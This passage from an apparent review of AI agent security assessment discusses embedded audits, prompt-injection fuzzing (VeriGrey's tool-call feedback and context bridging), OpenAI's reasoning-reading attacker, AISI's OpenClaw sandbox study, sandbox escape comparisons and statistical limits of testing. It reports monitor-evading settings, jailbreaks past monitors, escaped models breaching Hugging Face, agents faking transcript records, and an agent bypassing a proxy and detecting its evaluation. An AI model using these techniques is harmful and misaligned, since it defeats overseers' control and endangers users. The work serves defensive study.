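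Inside knowledge mattered more clearly in a later review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's monitoring of the agents its own staff use, a system that customers could not have tested. Changing one setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, which greatly reduced the chance that Anthropic would monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

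Inside access therefore matters most for findings about monitoring and internal systems. It matters less for flaws that an attacker can trigger through the product, although it can still let the developer fix them before customers are exposed. Perplexity had that chance in April 2025, three months before Brave's report.

Inside evidence can also be incomplete or false. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's package-mirror incident of July 2026, in which the escaped models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands or output differ from what happened. Even a reviewer with the developer's logs may need an independent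 record to check them against.

### Who commissions and publishes reviews

Developers usually decide whether a cooperative review happens and how much access the reviewers get. Perplexity paid for the Comet audit, and OpenAI and Anthropic worked with CAISI and AISI voluntarily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says both institutes had access to the company's systems at several stages of development. A year later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release tests. AISI could still find flaws after the release, but it had lost the chance to influence the safeguards beforehand.

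OpenAI continued to work with AISI in at least one area. The contents page of its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists an AISI test of safeguards against cyberattacks.

The developer may also control what the public learns. The detailed accounts of the ChatGPT Agent and biological-misuse reviews come from OpenAI, the company under review. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same for CAISI. OpenAI withheld details of prompt injection attacks from its system card to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but the omission prevents readers from checking how much inside knowledge an attack required.

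Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. The four reviews here all found serious flaws, so these developers were either wrong about what to expect or willing to hear bad news. Published reviews may also over-represent cases in which reviewers found a flaw and the developer promptly fixed it, because a review that found nothing is dull to read and a developer has little reason to publicise a flaw it has not fixed. Readers therefore cannot infer from the number of published successes how often cooperative reviews succeed, or how secure agents are in general.

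IBM's paper avoids part of this problem by leaving out the products' names. This reduced the risk to the developers' reputations and let the researchers describe assumptions that a named company might have preferred to keep private. But customers cannot tell whether they used either product.

### Embedded assessments and sandbox settings

An embedded assessment gives independent reviewers access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. The reviewers can test internal systems, interview staff and read documents. Charnock and colleagues propose such assessments mainly for the risks of AI that developers use internally, but reviewers could also use them to answer questions about deployed products.

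The first two reviews were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. Besides the misleading setting, METR found that the system missed agents started by other agents, and that basic jailbreaks reliably got past the monitors. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident, although they had planned for two. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

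Neither assessment examined a sandbox's configuration. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has tested the security controls and permissions of a developer's internal agents, and they expect developers to hesitate to allow one. Sandbox settings, access rules and limits on outgoing traffic could show an attacker where to look for a way out. Reviewers working inside the company might also see unrelated secrets, and a court could later order disclosure of what they wrote. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

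The security argument for withholding details from a reviewer is stronger for some settings than for others. Customers who can run code in a sandbox can already discover many of its properties, as Willison did when he found the address of ChatGPT's package mirror, so withholding those gives little protection. The rules on the servers outside the sandbox are harder to discover, so a leak would help an attacker more, but an outside reviewer also needs the most help to check those rules.

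A developer can let reviewers see sensitive settings without letting them take copies away. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned computers, secure rooms, activity logs, restrictions on notes, and a waiting period before a reviewer may join a competitor. Reviewers can also attack a separate copy of a deployed product. IBM's testers did this in their first test, using the infrastructure diagram, so they could try to break out without disrupting the live service. The results apply to the live service only if the copy has the same settings, which someone with access to both would have to confirm.

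Publication rules also affect how useful such a review is to outsiders. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right to redact, covering sensitive details but not merely embarrassing findings. Reviewers would publish detailed reports at least every three months and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Some contracts might instead include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings. More developers might then agree to a review, but the public would learn only that it had taken place.

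The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded reviewers, and Anthropic's has promised them ongoing access. Ongoing access would give the company less freedom to choose a favourable moment for a review. It would also let reviewers check a sandbox's settings again after each change, which would help because every map of a sandbox can go out of date.

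## Controlled experiments on tests and sandboxes

Each review so far combined one product with one team's skill, time and access, so it is hard to tell how much each of these contributed to a finding. IBM's testers, for example, thought access to the code had saved them time, but nobody repeated their work without that access. A controlled experiment can separate these effects by changing one condition and keeping the others the same.

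### What a tester gains by seeing tool calls

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared a grey-box search for prompt injections with a black-box one. Both searches use fuzzing, in which software generates many variations of an input and runs the target on each. A black-box fuzzer records only the result, while a grey-box fuzzer also records part of what happened during the run and generates more variations of any input that caused new behaviour.

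Tests of ordinary programs usually track which branches of the code ran. This works poorly for agents, because the surrounding software can run much the same code whether the agent reads a file or overwrites it. VeriGrey tracks the sequence of tool calls instead. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026), a study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, also supports recording these steps, because an agent can do something unsafe along the way and still end with a harmless-looking reply.

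The search works as follows:

1. The tester adds a logging layer around the agent's tools, then chooses an ordinary user task and several attacker's goals, such as sending a private file to an outside server.
2. For each goal, VeriGrey puts a standard injection where the agent will read it and records the tool calls that follow.
3. VeriGrey picks one injection to vary. It makes more variations if the injection led to a new tool, a new step from one tool to another, or a new overall sequence.
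4. A language model rewrites the injection, using the failed text and the resulting tool calls as clues.
5. The agent runs again. VeriGrey saves any injection that achieves its goal. It also keeps a failed injection for further rewriting if the tool calls were new.
6. The search returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

A test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, shows how the signal can help. Gemini CLI twice tried to carry out an injected request for the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, but failed for technical reasons. A tester who saw only the results would have counted two failures. VeriGrey detected that each attempt had used a new shell command. A later attempt succeeded.

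VeriGrey has a second advantage over the black-box baseline. When it rewrites an injection, it presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task, a technique Zhang and colleagues call context bridging. The baseline does not use this technique, ignores tool calls, and varies every injection once.

The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated agents for office work, messaging, travel and banking. It ran a separate search of up to 100 agent runs for each of the benchmark's 97 user tasks, which had an average of 8.7 attacker goals each. The score is the share of these goals that the agent carried out at least once.

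| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

Only part of the 33-point gain with GPT-4.1, the paper's main result, comes from seeing tool calls. Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey with each of its two advantages turned off.

| Context bridging | Tool-call feedback | Goals achieved with GPT-4.1 |
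|---|---|---|
| No | No (the baseline) | 37.7% |
| No | Yes | 44.0% |
| Yes | No | 59.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 70.7% |

Tool-call feedback added about 6 points without context bridging and 11 points with it. The first figure is approximate because the baseline may differ from VeriGrey in other small ways. Context bridging requires a good guess about the user's task but no view inside the agent, so a black-box tester could use it too. Context bridging alone would have provided about two-thirds of the 33-point gain.

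Feedback mattered most for difficult goals. Without it, the success rate fell by half on the hardest group, from 43.3% to 21.6%, but only from 88.1% to 79.1% on the easy group. Hard goals usually take more steps, so a failed attempt is more likely to contain useful partial progress.

The weaker test also made some defences look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues tried four defences on about a third of the tasks. One of them, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after every tool call.

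| Defence | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Marking tool output as data | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| Injection detector | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Allowing only tools chosen before the task starts | 12.8% | 17.4% |

A developer who used only the baseline would have concluded that prompt sandwiching stopped more than half of the successful attacks. Prompt sandwiching made little difference against VeriGrey. The injection detector worked better, but with no attack present, it reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 85.0% to 50.4%. Restricting the tools in advance reduced that share only to 81.7%.

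Zhang and colleagues then tested two real products. Gemini CLI had to fix a bug and run a security scan with a tool the attacker controlled. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals, while the baseline achieved six. The three extra goals all involved files outside the project folder, which many of Gemini CLI's tools could not access but its command-line tool could. The researchers had allowed every action in advance, so the experiment does not show how often a user who reviews each command would be harmed.

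The researchers also tested ten malicious skills, which are add-ons that combine instructions with code, on OpenClaw. Only one of the original skills worked, whichever of three models OpenClaw used. After VeriGrey rewrote them, all ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. The original skills were therefore a weak test, but the results do not show how much visibility into the agent helped, because the researchers did not report a black-box search on the same skills. In one case, OpenClaw recognised that a skill's description was probably an attack and still ran the attacker's command.

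Anyone can add logging to Gemini CLI or OpenClaw because their code is public. An outsider can also get the tool calls from some other products, such as Codex CLI, by recording the client's traffic. An outsider can't use this method on a hosted agent that returns only a final reply, and the AgentDojo results are not enough to predict how many more flaws the agent's vendor would find by using it.

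### An attacker that reads the target's reasoning

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that can observe much more than tool calls. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained to target the browser's agent, using reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that leads to success.

The attacking model can send a draft of its attack to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if it had encountered the injection. The simulator returns the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to customers. The attacking model can revise and test the draft several times before submitting a final version. The reasoning could show, for example, whether the agent overlooked an instruction or noticed it and decided not to comply. Those two failures might produce the same tool calls but require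 different changes to the attack.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. It trained a new version of the agent against the attacks, strengthened other safeguards and released the update to all Atlas users.

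OpenAI does not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after the update, or compare this attacker with one that could not read the agent's reasoning. The attacker also had a capable model, special training and a lot of computing power, any of which might explain most of its success. OpenAI could measure how much reading the reasoning helps by running the same attacker, with the same amount of computing power, on three kinds of feedback: success or failure alone, the agent's actions, and the actions with the reasoning.

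OpenAI argues that access to the reasoning gives its attacker an advantage over outsiders. This is plausible, especially since a much simpler signal also helped in VeriGrey. But the published evidence includes no estimate of how large the advantage was or how well the updated Atlas resisted new attacks.

### Stop rules and the cost of testing

Outsiders who test a hosted agent usually pay for each exchange and may reach usage limits. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab designed to make good use of a limited testing budget. It has separate methods for testing the servers that host AI software, the tools an agent uses, the agent's behaviour and the underlying model.

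To test behaviour, a language model talks to the agent as a user would. It first tries to find out what the agent can do. Four workers then look for leaked data, misuse of tools, indirect prompt injection and access to other people's information. They follow three rules to limit the number of messages:

- If the agent seems to lack the capability that an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe.
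- The worker begins with direct requests and tries disguised requests or jailbreaks only after a refusal.
- Once the worker has confirmed one example of a type of flaw, it stops looking for that type.

The final report gives the total number of dialogue exchanges as a measure of effort, which is useful because a method may find more flaws only because it made more attempts. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by giving VeriGrey and its baseline equal limits on agent runs.

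Yang and colleagues do not give a detection rate for the agent tests, so it is unclear how many flaws the rules cause the framework to miss. The capability rule depends on what the tester learns through conversation, and agents can describe themselves wrongly, as GPT-4 did when it listed its sandbox's supposed rules. If an agent fails to mention a tool, that tool may get only one probe. The stop rule saves money when the aim is to show that a flaw exists, but it does not show how often the attack works or whether there are other flaws of the same type.

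The framework's evidence also varies in strength. In one test, the worker asks the agent to open a web page that contains a secret token. A returned token is hard to fake, as is a matching hash. The framework also counts command output as objective evidence, although predictable output is weaker evidence.

Yang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on another part of AI-Infra-Guard, the scanner that checks skills for malicious content. They kept the scanner's instructions the same and changed only the model. On the lab's own benchmark, nine models detected between 94.9% and 99.7% of the bad skills. Their false-alarm rates varied much more, from 1.2% to 18.7%. Two reviewers using different models could therefore run the same scanner on the same skills and report quite different numbers of problems. The results apply to files examined before use, so they don't show how well the framework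 tests a live agent.

### An agent that identified its operators

On 20 April 2026, AISI published a study in which an agent did the work of an inside-out reviewer. Staff placed OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. They blocked outside connections, except through internal proxies that gave the agent access to language models. After each round, they tried to remove the clues it had used.

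AISI reports five kinds of information that leaked.

| Source of the clue | What OpenClaw worked out |
|---|---|
| Domain names in network settings and security certificates | The organisation was AISI |
| A username in the settings for looking up network addresses | The full name of an employee |
| Hardware identifiers and version strings | The cloud provider and the hardware in use |
| OpenClaw's own configuration files | How AISI routed and authenticated requests to models |
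| A list of more than 1,000 fine-tuned models | The order of AISI's research themes |

OpenClaw obtained all of this information without escaping the sandbox. Most of the clues were settings or files with an ordinary purpose. The model names came from a single request to a service that the sandbox could contact.

To hide its internal addresses, AISI added another proxy layer, which showed the agent only dummy access keys and addresses. OpenClaw bypassed the proxy, connected directly to the services and read their security certificates, which contained AISI's domain name. The dummy addresses had hidden the information only from an agent that used the proxy. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company that summarised the full paper, AISI then added network rules that forced all outside traffic through the proxy.

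Removing every clue from a test environment may leave it so empty that the agent suspects a test. OpenClaw did infer that it was in an evaluation sandbox. An agent that knows this may behave differently than in normal use, or deliberately perform badly. A vendor that gives reviewers a stripped-down copy of its product may therefore protect its secrets but get less realistic results.

AISI had told OpenClaw to investigate, so the study shows what the agent could discover, not how likely it would be to look during ordinary work. The agent also used what it already knew about AISI's research, which might have made this sandbox easier to identify than an obscure company's. Reviewers of another product can use the table to decide where to look, but not to predict what they will find. Customers already know which company runs ChatGPT, for example, but finding employees' names or a list of unreleased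 models in its sandbox could help an attacker.

### Five sandbox products compared

The AISI study examined one sandbox in depth. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that developers can install to run code written by AI, all on the same server with default settings. Three use microVMs, one is gVisor, and one uses containers.

They used six criteria:

- **Host attack surface:** how much of the system an attacker's code can reach. One test checked 14 features that past attacks on Linux and containers had used.
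- **Leakage:** how many of 28 checks revealed details of the host, such as its processor or disks.
- **Layering:** whether the operator can add seven standard Linux protections without changing the product's source code.
- **Vulnerability history:** flaws published over two years in the engine, the underlying software that isolates the code.
- **Patching:** how quickly the product adopts fixes from the engine's developers.
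- **Fuzzing:** whether the engine's developers publicly and continuously test it with unusual inputs.

| Product and engine | Features reachable, of 14 | Details leaked, of 28 | Protections blocked, of 7 | Published flaws (escapes) | Engine updates | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor, microVM) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 (1) | None for 471 days | Test code exists, but no regular runs |
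| e2b, self-hosted (Firecracker, microVM) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2) | None for 399 days | None |
| microsandbox (libkrun, microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Current | None |
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0) | Current | Continuous |
| Daytona (runc, container) | 11 | 10 | 5 | 4 (4) | Current | Two narrow tests |

"Escapes" here includes flaws that could help an attacker reach the host, even if nobody has published a complete attack. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* finds that advanced models can reliably break out of containers that have common configuration mistakes.

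The type of sandbox was a good predictor of how much it leaked about the host. The microVMs leaked almost nothing, gVisor leaked two details and Daytona leaked ten. Daytona's leaks included the serial numbers of the host's disks, which could let an attacker recognise the same machine later. OpenClaw had used similar hardware details in the AISI study.

Other results depended more on how each company had built its product. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode, which containers do not require. This mode turns off several of Linux's usual protections, and operators cannot restore them without editing the source code. The microVM products let operators add every protection that applied, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov mostly inferred this from the code and did not check that the products still worked with the protections added.

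Patching also varied by product. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. But arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases and lacked the fix for a serious flaw that could let code escape to the host. Daytona had the weakest isolation of the five, but its standard installation included all the recent fixes to its engine.

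gVisor's developers worked in a different order, releasing fixes for four recent flaws 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public. This protected operators who updated regularly. Someone who kept an old version would have had no public warning, although an attacker could have learned about the flaw by studying the change in gVisor's source code.

No single criterion reliably measures safety. Firecracker permits only 55 kinds of system call to the host, the fewest the researchers measured, yet both of its recent flaws could help an attacker reach the host. The flaws were in Firecracker's own software, and restricting system calls does not remove them. Cloud Hypervisor had test code for the component that contained its escape flaw, but its developers checked only that the code compiled and did not run it regularly. An outside security researcher found the flaw instead.

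Libkrun's lack of published flaws is also hard to interpret. Its developers have no public fuzzing programme, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its security. Libkrun may have few flaws, or researchers may not have looked for them, so the study leaves it out of the vulnerability ranking.

Sandboxes with the same score can carry different risks. Microsandbox and Daytona both allowed access to 11 of the 14 features, but only Daytona's containers share the host's kernel. An attacker in microsandbox would normally need another flaw to escape the virtual machine.

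Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that only gVisor met their standard for escape resistance without reservations, but e2b and microsandbox hid the host better. No product fully met the standards for escape resistance, leakage, layering and patching together, and they do not rank the products overall. An operator has to decide which of these standards matters most for the code and data involved.

The results are even harder to apply to an agent on a vendor's servers. A customer may know that a vendor uses gVisor, for example, but not which version it runs or how it has changed the settings. Even for e2b, one of the five products in the study, the researchers could not find out which version of Firecracker the company's own cloud service used, and they rated its patching "opaque".

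The study also assumes that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machines, so it does not test whether one customer can reach another's data. It leaves outgoing connections and stored passwords for later work. Being able to reach internal storage from a container, as IBM's testers did, would not have affected any of the six results. A customer who can run code in a hosted sandbox could repeat the leakage checks, but would need the vendor's help to confirm the engine's version and whether it has the latest fixes.

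## What a review can and cannot prove

If a reviewer can repeatedly use one account to read a file that belongs to another, the sandbox does not keep users apart in the version tested. If the reviewer tries a thousand times and fails, the sandbox may keep users apart, or the next attempt may succeed. Observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry of computer security.

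### Why failed attacks prove so little

Dijkstra (1969) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a computer at his university that, according to its documentation, could multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could say in advance which ones, so users needed all of them to be right.

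*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for small systems, where the possible inputs are few enough for a tester to try them all. An agent accepts almost any text or file, in any order, so nobody can test it exhaustively.

Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. A proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once, but it applies only to what it describes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a thief who took $31 million from the Ethereum platform in July 2017. Experts had formally verified the protocol, but the thief exploited a flaw in its implementation.

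Herley also concludes from this asymmetry that, while one successful attack refutes the claim that a safeguard is sufficient, no experiment can refute the claim that it is necessary. That would require showing that a system without the safeguard is secure, which no experiment can do. If a review says that an agent must run in a virtual machine to be safe, readers should therefore look for the reasoning behind the advice.

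*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as scientific theories do, with each counterexample forcing a revision. This happened with Comet in August 2025, when one of Brave's tests suggested that Perplexity had fixed a flaw and a later test showed that it had not. A claim that survives serious attempts to refute it deserves more trust than an untested one, but how much more depends on what those attempts could have detected.

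### Two sandboxes that give the same answers

Suppose a vendor is choosing between two designs for storing files. Design A gives each customer a separate disk. Design B puts all customers' files on one disk and uses a filter to hide each customer's files from the others. A reviewer opens two accounts, Ann's and Ben's, and leaves a marker file in each.

| Test | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
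| Ann lists her files | Her own marker | Her own marker |
| Ann opens her marker | Its contents | Its contents |
| Ann looks for Ben's folder | "No such folder" | "No such folder" |
| Ann opens Ben's marker by its exact name | "No such file" | "No such file" |

The answers are identical, but in Design B a single bug in the filter could expose every customer's files.

The filter might already have such a bug. Suppose a developer left in a maintenance code of 20 random lower-case letters, and anyone who types it sees the whole disk. There are about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible codes. A reviewer trying a million codes a second would need hundreds of trillions of years to find the right one, while someone reading the filter's source code might notice the exception in minutes.

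Some differences never affect the answers. When Ann deletes a file, the vendor may erase it or merely stop showing it to her. If the product never uses the retained copy, no test through the product can reveal it, so someone has to look at the server.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

A reviewer can catch some violations in a single run. If the rule is that an agent must not write to the network after reading a file, one recording of the agent doing so is enough to show a violation. A single run may not reveal a violation of the rule "no secret influences any output", because each run may look harmless by itself.

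Some leaks are visible only when a reviewer compares two runs. An agent that can read a salary file might tell a stranger, "I'm free at three," which looks harmless on its own. In a second run, only the salary is different, and the agent replies, "I'm free at four." If the agent is otherwise predictable, the stranger can learn something about the salary from the meeting time.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, turned this observation into a general theory. Let *T* be the set of all runs that a system can produce. An ordinary rule is a set *P* of permitted runs, and the system obeys it if every one of its runs is permitted:

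*T* ⊆ *P*.

A hyperproperty is a set *H* of permitted systems, where each system is itself a set of runs. The system obeys it if its whole set of runs is one of those permitted:

*T* ∈ *H*.

Clarkson and Schneider found that every policy they investigated on the flow of secret information was a hyperproperty, a rule about sets of runs, that no rule about single runs could express. The number of runs needed to expose a violation varies. In their example, a secret is split into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, an observer has to consider *k* runs together to detect the leak. For the same reason, a filter that checks an agent's messages one at a time could miss a password leaking one character per session.

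Random behaviour makes the problem harder. One policy for such systems requires that, for any two runs, a third is possible with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. No finite set of observations can show that a system violates this policy, because the missing run might still appear later.

Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system obeys a policy that the *possible* outputs must not depend on secrets. It can still leak the secret through how often each output appears. If it chooses among the three options with equal probability, the output matches the secret two-thirds of the time, so someone who watches 30 runs can make a very good guess. If an update removes the first two options, the system does nothing it could not do before, but it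 now always reveals the secret. Removing behaviours from a system can therefore make it violate a policy it previously obeyed.

A reviewer can apply the theory by creating two test accounts that differ only in one private document. The reviewer gives the agent the same task in both accounts and compares what reaches an outside server. If the document contains a long random marker and the marker reaches the server, one run is enough to show a leak. Detecting a subtler leak, such as a change in the agent's choice of words, requires many runs with each document and a comparison of how often each output appears. Both accounts must also start in the same state, which is hard to ensure when old files can survive into a new conversation.

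### What 300 failed attacks establish

A reviewer who cannot prove that an attack never works can still limit how often it is likely to work. Suppose that 300 independent attempts all fail. If each attempt had probability *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099.

The reviewer can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. This confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, at least 95% of such series would contain a success.

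A rate of 1% may still be dangerous. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.87.

| Success rate to rule out | Failed attempts needed, at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance of success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2% |

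To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, a reviewer must make about 11,700 attempts without a success. The reviewer needs roughly 58 attempts for each of the attacker's, however many the attacker makes. An outsider who pays for each exchange with a hosted agent can rarely afford that many, while an attacker can put one hostile page on a busy website and let other people's agents make the attempts.

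The result also applies only to the kind of attempt the reviewer made, so it doesn't cover attacks that nobody thought of. Three hundred runs of one injection give an upper bound on the success rate of that injection, while three hundred different injections from the same generator give an upper bound on the average success rate of that generator's output.

Test results may also be far from independent, as repeated refusals by one model show. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes tests whose results vary at random from tests whose results depend on what earlier tests left behind. Standard statistics can handle the first kind. For the second, he recommends restoring the program and its whole environment to exactly the same state before each test. A developer can do this with a copy of the agent, but a customer cannot reset the vendor's servers.

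### Estimating undiscovered behaviour

A count of failed attacks leaves out everything else that happened during the tests. The Good–Turing estimate uses some of that information. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while working on the German navy's Enigma machine in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose a reviewer runs 500 varied tests on an agent and records the sequence of tool calls in each. Some sequences appear dozens of times, but six appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next test will produce a sequence not yet seen is

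6 / 500 = 1.2%.

The tests nearly missed the six rare sequences. If there are many such near misses, the tests probably missed other rare sequences. If every sequence had appeared many times, the reviewer would have less reason to expect a new one.

Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing by comparing it to a wildlife survey. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest find the common species quickly but miss many rare ones, so they have developed ways to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Böhme treats each test as a captured insect and each program behaviour as a species, so the first test to expose a flaw counts as finding a new species. If no flaw has appeared, the chance that the next test exposes one cannot be greater than the chance that it shows a new behaviour. In the example, the estimated upper limit on that chance is 1.2%.

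The same counts can help a reviewer decide whether to continue. Suppose three sequences appeared exactly twice. One of the formulas that Böhme borrows from ecology then estimates the number of undiscovered sequences as

6<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 3) = 6.

Another predicts that 500 more tests would reveal about four of the six and reduce the chance of a new sequence on the next test to about 0.4%.

The earlier method would have given a lower figure for the first 500 tests, since 500 failed attacks rule out a success rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. But the 0.6% limit covers only successful attacks, while the 1.2% estimate covers anything new the agent does. The estimate has no confidence level, but it indicates that the tests have not yet covered all of the agent's behavior.

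Böhme developed the method partly because of a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and researchers decided when to stop mostly by experience. An estimate of the remaining risk would give them a threshold they could state and check.

Some computer scientists doubt that anyone can extrapolate from tests in this way. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical loads because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but software can behave perfectly on one input and fail on the next. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that even a year of fuzzing without a discovery gives no confidence that a program is free of flaws. His estimate avoids part of this objection because it concerns only the chance that the next test will find a flaw, and a flaw can exist even if that chance is tiny.

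Böhme also states that the estimate covers only flaws that the tester can recognise and inputs that the testing method can produce. A reviewer who sees only an agent's final reply may not count a leak through a hidden tool call. Someone who tests an agent only with hostile web pages learns nothing from the estimate about hostile calendar invitations.

The way behaviours are counted can also distort the result. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The usual Good–Turing formula divides that number by the number of tests, giving an impossible probability of 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such element. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real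 programs, the median error of their estimate was one-fifth that of Good–Turing.

Tests of an agent can have the same problem if the reviewer counts individual tools or files instead of whole sequences, because one unusual run may reveal several tools or files at once. If all six rare behaviours had come from two tests, the better estimate would be 2 / 500, or 0.4%.

### Attackers who learn and products that change

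These calculations assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from failures can raise that chance. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack starts with a 0.1% success rate and the attacker doubles it after every 50 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is then 53%, compared with 18% if the rate had stayed constant. Real improvements can be much larger, as Chen and colleagues found when an automated attacker revised their injections.

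Fuzzers that learn from feedback cause the same problem for the Good–Turing estimate. In his first experiments, Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate even for AFL, which adapts. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk when the search adapts, because the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. An engineer who trusted such an estimate might stop testing far too early.

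The Good–Turing estimate can therefore be too high when several behaviours appear together and too low when the search improves, and a reviewer cannot assume that the two errors cancel out. Böhme claims only that the method estimates the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient tool, would find something the assessor missed.

Updates also break the assumption. Suppose a vendor changes an agent without notice halfway through 300 failed attacks. Only 150 of them tested the current version, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 2% instead of 1%. If the change came after the last attempt, the reviewer has no direct evidence about the current version. ChatGPT's container apparently changed without notice during 2026.

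A reviewer can repeat a small set of tests at intervals to look for changes, but small sets miss many of them. If an update raises an attack's success rate from zero to 5%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 repetitions of the attack will fail. Changes to the model can also undermine a review done with the developer's help. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change so much between an early review and its release that the results no longer describe the deployed version. It recommends stable access to the same version so that other reviewers can repeat the tests.

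### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the limits of testing are a reason to give auditors more access. They define white-box access as full access to a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and internal calculations, with the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as source code, documentation and deployment details. A security reviewer who wants to see a sandbox's settings is mainly asking for outside-the-box access.

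Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box. Dijkstra made a similar argument about software, that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Auditors who can only query the system have to guess which queries matter, so they are likely to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also cannot test a component such as an output filter separately from the rest of the system. If the developer knows which tests the auditors will use, it can correct the answers to those tests and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

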